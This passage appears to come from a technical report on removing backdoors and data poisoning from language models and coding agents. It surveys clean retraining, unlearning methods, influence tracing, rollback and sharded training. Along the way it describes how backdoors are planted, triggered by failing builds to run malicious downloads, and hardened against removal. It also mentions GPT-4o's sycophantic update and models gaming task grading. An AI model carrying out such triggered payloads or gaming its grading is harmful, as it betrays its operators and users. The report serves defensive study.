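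Reinforcement learning may have changed the weights too little to affect the backdoor, since it used a twentieth as many updates as the fine-tuning and a learning rate a hundred times lower. The results therefore don't show that it protects backdoors. The result for the 30-billion-parameter model also comes from a damaged model. Installing the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark tasks it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, and clean training never restored its performance.

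More training on the same data did little. Another 3,100 updates took the 7-billion-parameter model from 20 uploads to 17, and 800 more took it to 16. When the researchers switched to 4,871 trajectories the model had not seen, the count fell to 2 after 3,100 updates. This fits the idea that a model stops changing once it has learned its clean examples. But the comparison isn't a fair test of fresh data, because the new trajectories were failed attempts and that run was much longer. The researchers also didn't check whether the model still worked well afterwards.

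Two uploads in 100 is still a problem if the agent encounters the trigger often. If each encounter carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one upload exceeds 50% after 35 encounters. A busy company might have that many failing builds in a week.

Clean logs from the same work may not be the best data for removing a backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's data and the developer's data could share some coding tasks. Supervised fine-tuning then left the attack working in 40% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the table. Zhan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but the company's clean and poisoned logs would overlap similarly.

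The paper also showed that an attacker who prepares a model to withstand clean training can keep the backdoor's success rate at 74% on the 7-billion-parameter model. This is a serious concern for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. It is less serious for the company, because the preparation requires access to the weights, which an attacker who only publishes a web page doesn't have.

### Poison from the first stage of training

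An agent's model normally goes through several rounds of training after it has learned from general text, and these might remove anything harmful it picked up from that text. The pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues is the best test of this so far. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, then put the models through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

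With ordinary file paths as the trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The 10.5% is an average over three training runs, one of which produced the 20% mentioned earlier. At the lowest dose, the rate was 1.4% with the trigger, as mentioned earlier, and zero on the same tasks without it.

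Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor visible. Before it, the attack rarely worked because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Training on clean data taught the model this format, and it then produced the payload more often. A developer who tested only the original model would have missed most of the danger. The experiment also can't show how much of the backdoor fine-tuning erased, because there was no meaningful earlier success rate to compare with.

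The backdoor's final success rate rose with model size. With file paths as the trigger, it was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the largest, with 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested.

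These rates, which again allow the attacker 32 attempts per prompt, also depended on the form of the poison. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poison as example conversations, the final rate was only 3.2% with file paths and zero with the rare string. An agent's logs look much more like example conversations than like the documents that produced the 92.7% rate, so that rate probably overstates the effect poisoned logs would have.

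### A backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning removed

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) had much more success removing backdoors with further training. They trained adapters for Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 coding examples. A fifth of these were copies of one request for encryption code, answered with code that contained the attacker's secret key. The most effective adapters reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly.

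After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, not one character of the key appeared in the answers. The perplexity of the malicious answer also rose, from close to 1 in the successful adapters to above 750. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so a value close to 1 means that the model gave almost all the probability to each token of the malicious answer.

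Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why their result conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*. One is that their test was stricter: it looked for an exact key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any code with the right kind of flaw. A model could therefore miss the key and still do something harmful. But strictness can't be the main reason, because Zhan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both required the attacker's exact server address, and their backdoors survived. The high perplexity also suggests that the model had lost the malicious answer altogether, rather than just getting a few characters wrong.

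The other reason is the overlap between the backdoor and the clean data. Lin and colleagues describe their backdoor as outside the range of the clean data, and the one in *Sleeper Agents* as within it. It isn't obvious why that would make theirs easier to remove, and the opposite description seems to fit at least as well. Their trigger was a complete coding request, much like the requests in the clean data, so a model that learned to answer those properly would probably answer the trigger differently too. In *Sleeper Agents* and in Zhan's experiments, the trigger was a separate mark that never appeared in the clean data.

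If this is right, the company's chance of removing the backdoor depends on what its adapter has learned. If the model adds the download whenever a build fails, training on clean logs should help a good deal, because they show failing builds without the download. If it has learned to obey the wording on the attacker's page, as the student models did in Boisvert and colleagues' environment attack, training on ordinary logs may leave the behavior intact, because they won't contain that wording.

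The amount of clean training probably also explains some of the disagreement. *MirageBackdoor* used only 1,000 clean examples, while Lin and colleagues trained for up to 100 passes through their data.

How deeply the original training instilled a behaviour may also affect whether later training removes it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-weight model that had learned to avoid self-interested misbehaviour. One had learned this from fine-tuning alone, while the other had first been trained on a large set of documents written to instil the same outlook. During later training on unrelated, harmless examples, the version with fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of the effect, and the version also trained on documents lost up to 39%. The comparison used one run per version and the behaviour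 had no trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors. The result fits the contrast between Lin's adapters, which clean training wiped, and the poison that Hu and colleagues put into pretraining.

The Llama replication complicates this explanation. More backdoor training generally made backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove, but the only model whose backdoor survived every attempt to remove it had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others.

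In De la Fuente and Conmy's result, further training removed a behaviour the developers wanted. A company that trains an agent on clean logs for long enough to erase a backdoor could also erase some of the agent's safety training, and a test of coding ability wouldn't reveal the loss.

### Planting a second backdoor

If the trigger is known, a developer can use targeted unlearning. If it isn't, the developer can train the model on something that might resemble it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step version of this idea on Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender first installs a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

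Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 cases and partly in 10. In another 19, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. The second step was more effective, and after it the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

The original backdoor never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately choose a second one of the same kind. Removal may also have been easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers had trained each backdoored model to write a phrase acknowledging the trigger, and triggers of the same kind shared a phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase.

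An attacker can make the first step less effective by installing several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step still cleared 19 of 21. Even after the behaviour had gone, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's middle layers.

### When clean data hides or strengthens the poison

Clean training can also narrow the conditions under which a model misbehaves, which makes the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on harmful examples, such as insecure code, and then on harmless ones. They behaved well in ordinary tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training data. Models trained on a mix of the two kinds of data from the start did the same.

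In those experiments, the harmful data was effective by itself. Clarke and colleagues, whose bird-name experiment appeared in the previous section, found that clean data can also activate poison that would otherwise do nothing. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words, and a student model trained only on them never answered in German. A student trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered that one user in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

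Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the student still never used German after an equal number of steps on the poisoned lists alone. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the effect vanished in every setting they tried.

The effect of adding clean data also depends on its type. In a test closer to agents' work, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of its tasks under a system prompt that told it to. A student model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks were added, but was 6.0% when mathematics problems were added instead.

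These results all come from small models and from data mixed together during training. Clarke and colleagues didn't test clean training on a model that was already poisoned, so their result doesn't show that continued training will strengthen an existing backdoor. It is a reason not to rely on keeping the company's old batch and adding clean logs to dilute any poisoned trajectories it has missed. The company would do better to remove as many poisoned trajectories as it can first, since even with 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones to take hold.

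## Machine unlearning of poisoned training data

Machine unlearning specifies what a model should forget, usually by using the poisoned records, whereas training on clean logs only provides good examples. In the running example, the company would use the 200 trajectories that contain the malicious download to try to cancel their effect on the adapter, without training a new adapter from scratch.

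### Exact and approximate unlearning

In a live session, exact forgetting means reaching the same state as an agent that never received the item. Training is partly random because the software shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data usually give different weights. For training, exact forgetting therefore means that each possible set of weights is as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the item.

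Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the records to forget and $A(D)$ the model that training on $D$ produces. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

The right-hand side describes a model trained from the start without $F$. Approximate unlearning allows some difference. The usual formal version, borrowed from research on privacy, requires

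$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the procedure is exact.

For a purge, $S$ could be the set of models that run the payload when the trigger appears. If retraining without $F$ never produces such a model, the right-hand side is $\delta$, so unlearning leaves a working backdoor with probability at most $\delta$. But if $F$ misses some of the poisoned records, retraining may produce a backdoored model, and a perfect unlearning procedure would do so just as often.

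Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for some simple models. Most methods that engineers use on large neural networks lack such a proof. They are meant to approximate the retrained model, and only tests can show how close they get.

### Three ways to weaken a payload

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on its examples. Gradient ascent raises it on the poisoned ones, so the model becomes less likely to repeat them, while a retention term keeps the loss low on a set of clean records $C$. If $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss on record $z$ with weights $\theta$, the method minimises

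$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \in C}[\ell(\theta; z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \in F}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The loss on the poisoned records can rise without limit, so the method can keep distorting the weights long after the payload has stopped working. Engineers have to stop early or weight the retention term much more heavily.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of the methods in MemoRepair's comparison, treats the poisoned answers as ones that a user has rejected. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the model now gives to a poisoned answer, and $p_0$ the probability before unlearning. The objective is

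$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure eases. With $\beta = 1$, NPO starts by pushing as hard as gradient ascent. Once the poisoned answer is a tenth as likely as it was, the push is down to about 18% of its original strength, and at a hundredth it is about 2%. The model is therefore less likely to collapse.

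Another approach treats the backdoor as a direction in the space of weights. The defender takes a copy of the poisoned model, with weights $\theta_b$, and trains it further on examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's answer. This strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights $\theta_{b+}$. The defender then moves the original model the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{b+} - \theta_b, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_b - \alpha\tau$$

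Tests on held-out examples determine $\alpha$, the size of the move. The method depends on the model's useful abilities lying in other directions. Detaching an adapter is also a subtraction, but it removes everything the adapter learned.

Gradient ascent and NPO require the poisoned records, or at least good guesses about which records are poisoned. Subtraction doesn't require the original records, but the defender must know the trigger to make new examples with it. A defender who only suspects poisoning must find poisoned examples or reconstruct the trigger before using any of the three methods.

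### Eight methods and four attacks

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received every poisoned record and could use up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. The two models tested were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

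Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NegGrad+, which adds a retention term with 999 times the weight of the ascent term. Two more continued training on the remaining data, and one of these added random noise at each step. Another two changed only the last few layers, one by training them further and the other by retraining them from scratch. SCRUB trained a copy to imitate the original model except on the poisoned records, and SSD shrank the weights that mattered most to those records.

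The attacks had four different aims:

- An indiscriminate attack lowered accuracy on everything.
- A targeted attack made the image classifier mislabel one chosen picture.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer whenever a review contained a particular word.
- A Gaussian attack added random noise to some training inputs. It did no harm, but the researchers kept a record of the noise and could check whether the model still carried traces of it.

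None of the methods removed all four. The indiscriminate attack was the easiest to repair. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, the image classifier's accuracy was as follows after ten passes through the data:

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 63.8% |
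| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% (random guessing) |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Gradient ascent did somewhat better against those two in the image classifier, but the classifier lost well over 10% of its accuracy. Gradient ascent did not improve results similarly in GPT-2, where none of the methods removed the backdoor.

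The Gaussian attack also exposed a weakness in the standard test of unlearning, which checks whether the model's loss on a supposedly forgotten record is suspiciously low. Most of the methods did well on that test, but the noise scores showed that traces of the poison remained. In one run, noisy continued training reduced the score linking the image classifier to the recorded noise only from 0.35 to 0.23, while a model that had never seen the noise would score about zero.

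Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. First, poisoned records shift a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing the shift may take more steps than a small budget allows. Second, the shift is almost at right angles to the directions in which clean examples push the weights, so training on clean data barely reduces the poison's effect, however long it continues.

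They checked both explanations on linear and logistic regression, where each dataset has a single best solution, so the explanations are less certain for whole networks. The second explanation also doesn't fit the coding agents in the previous section very well, since clean training started to weaken their backdoors. Still, it is a reason to use the poisoned records directly, because clean data may contain little information about which way to move the weights.

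The conclusion was that unlearning was not yet "ready for prime time" and offered little advantage over retraining. The models were small even for the time, and a model misjudging a film review is very different from an agent running a download. But the methods were given every poisoned record, which an operator will seldom have. *MUBox* (2025), a later set of tests on image classifiers, also found that success varied greatly with the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing the influence of 2,500 poisoned images, but not with 5,000.

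### Methods designed for backdoors

Subtraction has since produced some of the best results. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After they poisoned 3% of the training data, three kinds of trigger worked 91–100% of the time. Subtracting a direction learned from 2,000 triggered examples lowered this to 2% or less, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on clean images.

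The same direction also worked on other models. The researchers extracted it from a classifier trained on one image collection and subtracted it from classifiers trained on two other collections with the same trigger. The attack then succeeded at most 5.1% of the time, although one model lost about 16% of its accuracy. A company that fine-tuned several models from the same original might therefore be able to clean them all with one direction.

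Their results also complicate the earlier conclusion about gradient ascent. On the larger of two CLIP models, it cut the success rates of four attacks from nearly 100% to 0.02% or less, with little loss of accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues suspect that a backdoor is more separate from other abilities in larger models, which would make it easier to remove. Gradient ascent could match subtraction after one or two passes through the triggered examples, but further passes often caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

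If the defender doesn't know the trigger, software called DECREE can try to reconstruct it from the poisoned model. Subtraction with reconstructed triggers left attack success at 15.3% in the worst of six cases and at 1.2% or less in the other five. But DECREE couldn't detect the most sophisticated of the four attacks, so this approach couldn't be used against it.

Another method starts from a detector. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, assumed that a user had downloaded a suspicious language model and had some clean examples but none of the training data. Their detector flags inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. An adapter then learns to answer the flagged inputs differently from the original model while still answering clean ones correctly. If $P$ is the flagged set, $C$ the clean set, and $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ the new and original models, the objective is

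$$L = -\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_0(x)\big)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in C}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. On short film reviews, the four attacks then succeeded at most 5.8% of the time across four models. The detector didn't have to be perfect. In one case it missed 44% of the triggered inputs, but the attack's success rate still fell to 5.5%. When the attacker trained the poisoned examples to look normal inside the model, the worst rate rose to 12.3%. The method does need triggered inputs to flag, so an operator may have to wait for someone to use the backdoor.

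### When the trigger acquires a new meaning

A low success rate for the original attack doesn't prove that the trigger has stopped mattering. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why gradient ascent can redirect a trigger instead of neutralising it. A classifier gives each possible answer $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $y^*$ is the attacker's answer, the gradient of the loss is

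$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \ne y^*$$

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score of the attacker's answer and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a sports story contains the trigger, and a news classifier gives 90% probability to the attacker's topic, 7% to business, 2% to world news and 1% to sport. Ascent raises the score for business seven times as much as the score for sport. The classifier may end up labelling stories with the trigger as business, and it would still pass a test that counts only the attacker's topic.

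Lowering the probability of the exact wording of a malicious command from the poisoned logs could make an agent switch to a slightly different version of the same command, since that may be the most likely alternative.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Their method, TICU, minimises

$$L = L_{\mathrm{clean}} + L_{\mathrm{pred}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{rep}} + 0.05\,\|\theta - \theta_b\|^2$$

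$L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean examples. $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ measures how much the trigger changes the model's answers, and $L_{\mathrm{rep}}$ measures how much it changes the model's internal representation of the text. The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values. The method first uses clustering software to pick out likely poisoned records, then estimates the trigger from them.

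The tests covered five language models, three datasets and three attacks. The main measure was accuracy on inputs containing the trigger, compared with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data only. TICU did better than the best of three other methods (NPO and two forms of gradient ascent) in 30 of the 45 combinations.

One of those combinations, on LLaMA-2, shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure. The model flipped to the attacker's answer 6% of the time after NPO and 20% of the time after TICU. But after NPO it classified only 67% of the triggered sentences correctly, with large differences between runs, while after TICU its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's 79%. NPO had apparently trained the model to avoid the attacker's answer even when it was correct.

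The DUP results may have the same problem. After purification, one Qwen model got about 13% of clean reviews wrong, but it never gave the attacker's answer when the trigger, a particular writing style, was present. A model that had never been backdoored would probably give that answer by mistake occasionally. The trigger may now push the model away from that answer, or the model may avoid it in general. Hu, Ding and colleagues measured attack success and accuracy on clean inputs, which can't settle the question.

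| Method | Models | What the defender had | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, known trigger | CLIP image classifiers | 2,000 triggered examples | 0–2.0% | About 96% of it kept |
| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | Two sizes of CLIP | Clean images | 0–15.3%, for three of four attacks | At least 90% of it kept |
| DUP | Four language models, the largest with 3 billion weights | Clean examples and flagged inputs | 0–5.8% | 84–92% |
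| TICU | Five language models, the largest with 7 billion weights | Clean examples and an estimated trigger | 5–69% | Mostly 90–95% |

The attacks themselves partly account for TICU's highest figures. Even the retrained models got only 74–81% of the rewritten sentences right, so awkward wording may have caused some of the flips. But there were also real failures on news stories with the same kind of trigger, where Mistral 7B was right 47% of the time after TICU, compared with 79% for the retrained model.

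None of the three studies tested an agent that uses tools. Their models chose a label for an image or a short text, while a coding agent writes long sequences of commands with no fixed list of possible answers. MemoRepair's test on a tool-using model is closer to the company's situation, but it concerned outdated information rather than a backdoor.

### When only some of the poison is known

The company has found 200 poisoned trajectories but may have missed others. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of an image classifier's training data. Even when the defender knew 80% of the manipulated pictures and retrained the model without them, the effect remained. If 500 pictures were poisoned, 100 would still be in the training set, enough to teach the model the same behaviour again.

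The same thing happens with any method that protects performance on "clean" data, because the supposedly clean data still contains poison. SSD gets around this by editing the weights without further training. It estimates how important each weight is to the known poison, $I_{F,i}$, and to the training data as a whole, $I_{D,i}$. If $I_{F,i} > \alpha I_{D,i}$, it shrinks the weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

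With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important to the poison as to the full dataset shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The undiscovered poison has little effect on $I_{D,i}$ because it is a small part of the dataset.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) changed SSD's importance estimate to produce fewer extreme values, which had caused SSD to shrink weights the model needed. It also added a stopping rule. The method lowers $\alpha$ step by step, editing more weights each time, until the model gives the attacker's label on the known poison only a fifth as often as before. Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a poor guide to when to stop, because successful unlearning should make the model's predictions differ from the wrong labels still hidden there.

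The table averages the results over two image datasets. A score of 100% means the model classified triggered images as accurately as one retrained without any poisoned data.

| Method | 10–100% of the poison known | One poisoned picture known | Change in accuracy, 10–100% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 19.5% | 0.0 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | 18.2% | −5.7 points |
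| Potion | 93.7% | 68.0% | −1.4 points |

The quick edit did better than retraining, but the trigger was a small patch of white pixels, one of the easier backdoors to remove. SSD failed against the attacks that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried, even when given every poisoned record. A payload in a coding agent may also share more weights with useful work than a white patch does. The company's agent has to be able to download programs, and shrinking the weights behind the malicious download could make it worse at legitimate downloads.

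### Tracing a bad output to its training records

A defender may have no poisoned records at all, only an example of the model misbehaving. Influence functions estimate which training records were responsible. For a bad output $b$ and a training record $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z, b) = \nabla \ell(b)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how training on the record $z$ changes the weights, and $\nabla \ell(b)$ describes how changing the weights affects the probability of the bad output $b$. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The full matrix is far too large to compute for a modern network, so software approximates it. With the sign chosen here, a large positive value means that training on $z$ made $b$ more likely.

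Used directly, these estimates are poor at finding poison. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested a standard version on image classifiers, and at most 3.2% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Their own method looks at how the estimates change:

1. Start with one image that the model has misclassified because of the attack.
2. Give it a random label and alter it, for example by blurring or rotating it.
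3. Recalculate the influence of every training record. The influence of poisoned records tends to collapse, because the altered image no longer matches the attacker's link between trigger and label. Most clean records change much less.
4. Repeat with other alterations, and flag the records whose influence falls sharply nearly every time.

In tests of three attacks on each of two datasets, retraining the model without the flagged records reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while the best rival methods did so in three.

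Still, only 2–37% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, depending on the attack. That may be acceptable if the training set is large. If the company's 200 poisoned trajectories made up a tenth of those flagged, it would discard 1,800 of its nearly 200,000 clean ones. Starting from more than one bad output also helps. In a test on another dataset, the share of flagged records that were poisoned rose from 49% with one bad output to 67% with five.

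False alarms affect the choice of unlearning method. SCRUB and SSD removed the backdoor but made the model less accurate, because they were also applied to clean records flagged by mistake. Retraining worked well despite the false alarms, and so did continued training without the flagged records, which took less computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues got worse results from continued training, perhaps because they allowed it less computing time or because their attacks were harder to undo.

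The share of poisoned records found was a poor guide to whether removing them would stop the attack. In one attack on ten-class image classification, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack completely. When the other 81% were removed instead, the attack still worked every time. In another attack, the defender had to remove nearly all the poisoned data.

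When Li, Li and colleagues started the search from a known poisoned training picture instead of a misclassified one, the method failed on one of the two datasets. The company should therefore start from a case in which its model ran the malicious download, not from the poisoned log. The method would need adapting because an agent's action has no simple label to change. The company could, for example, replace the malicious command with a harmless one and see which trajectories lose their influence.

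### Why forgotten behaviour can return

Unlearning objectives usually reward a model for no longer giving certain answers, and many different changes to the weights can achieve that. The smallest change may suppress the unwanted ability without removing it. Later training can undo the suppression, even if the new examples are unrelated to what the model was supposed to forget.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) demonstrated this with RMU, another of the methods in MemoRepair's comparison. RMU had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge from language models, but fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of it. Removing particular directions from the models' internal activity, which requires no training, also recovered most of it. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the models this knowledge, so it must still have been in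 the weights.

That experiment tested knowledge rather than triggered behaviour, but backdoors have shown similar signs. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the hostile phrase came back after the researchers reversed the pirate-style training that had suppressed it. The contrast between Lin's adapters and Hu's pretrained models suggests that a payload an adapter learned from a few hundred trajectories may be easier to erase than knowledge from a model's original training.

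Some safeguards against damaging the model during unlearning may make it easier for later training to restore the poisoning. TICU's last term penalises movement away from the poisoned weights. Removing this term raised the rate of flips to the attacker's answer from 9% to 41% in one test. But a model that stays close to its poisoned weights may also need less training to return to them.

This can happen without an attacker, because the company routinely fine-tunes its agent on new logs and any such update could restore the download. The attack success rates reported above for subtraction, DUP and TICU come from models tested straight after unlearning, so they don't measure how many of the backdoors would return after the next update.

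Attackers can exploit unlearning itself to plant a backdoor, so requests to forget data also need checking. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) covers literature that describes this threat.

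## Retraining and returning to an earlier model

An operator who doesn't trust unlearning can replace the poisoned weights with weights that were never trained on the payload. The operator can load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the exposure, detach the adapter trained on suspect logs, or retrain without the suspect records.

| Remedy | What the operator loses | What the operator must already have |
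|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model has learned since | The checkpoint, and the date when poisoned data first entered training |
| Detach the adapter | Everything that adapter learned | The original weights, and a record of what each adapter learned from |
| Retrain without suspect records | Computing time, and any clean records discarded by mistake | The training data and settings, a clean starting model, and a list of suspect records |

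The operator can use either of the first two remedies without identifying any poisoned records. For example, if the attacker's page went online in March, a checkpoint saved in February can't have been trained on it.

In the running example, detaching the adapter is the quickest remedy. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the model uses the weights

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W_0$ is a block of the original weights, which training leaves unchanged. $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller blocks that training adjusts, $r$ (the rank) sets their size, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to store against nearly 17 million in $W_0$, so keeping every version of an adapter costs little. Leaving out $BA$ restores $W_0$ exactly.

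Removing an adapter doesn't restore a clean model if engineers have merged it into the original weights and kept no separate copy, or if the original weights were poisoned. Removing an adapter can also reverse a purge. *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method, makes its corrections in adapters so that an operator can easily undo them. If the underlying model is poisoned, switching off those adapters brings the payload back.

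### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to withdraw a faulty model update that no attacker had caused. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please, even encouraging users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

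The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI initially thought they might have caused the problem together. The rollback removed all of them, which let the company act before it knew which was responsible but also discarded whatever was good in the update.

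A backdoor would be harder to handle by returning to an earlier model. Sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations, yet OpenAI missed it before release. The automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, and the company released the model although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. A backdoor that waits for a trigger could easily go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the previous version might be infected too. A company that updates its model as often as Cursor does would need to have kept a checkpoint from many versions back.

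After a rollback, the operator can recover some of the lost learning by repeating the later training without the suspect records. The earlier those records appeared in training, the more steps the operator must repeat. In Abdullah X's tests on a model with about 160 million weights, removing a block of records from late in training meant repeating 41% of the steps, and removing one from the middle meant repeating 80%.

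The logs needed to replay the 2.8-billion-weight model's training exactly came to about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, because two models with equal weights but different optimiser states will learn differently from the same data.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed preparing for deletions before training starts, so that each record can influence only a small part of the system. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

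1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let the models share nothing.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train its model on the first slice and save a copy, then train on the first two slices together and save another, and so on.
4. To answer a question, ask every model and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a record, find the model that learned from it, load the copy saved just before its slice came in, and repeat the training from there without it.

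Retraining only the model whose shard contained the deleted record, without that record, is exact unlearning because the other models never received it. Most of the reduction in retraining comes from sharding. For a single deletion, slicing reduces the retraining within a shard by an average of at most a third.

The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With $S$ shards, a given shard escapes one randomly placed record with probability $1 - 1/S$, and escapes all $K$ of them with probability $(1-1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

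$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right]$$

| Bad records, placed at random | Shards to retrain, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 20 | About 13 |
| 60 | About 19 |
| 200 | 20 |

In tests with the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting eight records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 categories, deleting 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points on a measure that gives the model five guesses. Each model had seen only a twentieth of the data, which was too little for such a hard task.

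Starting every model from one already trained on other images reduced the loss of accuracy. With ten shards and a different image collection, accuracy was about four points lower than without sharding. These results are more encouraging for adapters because adapters also start from a trained model.

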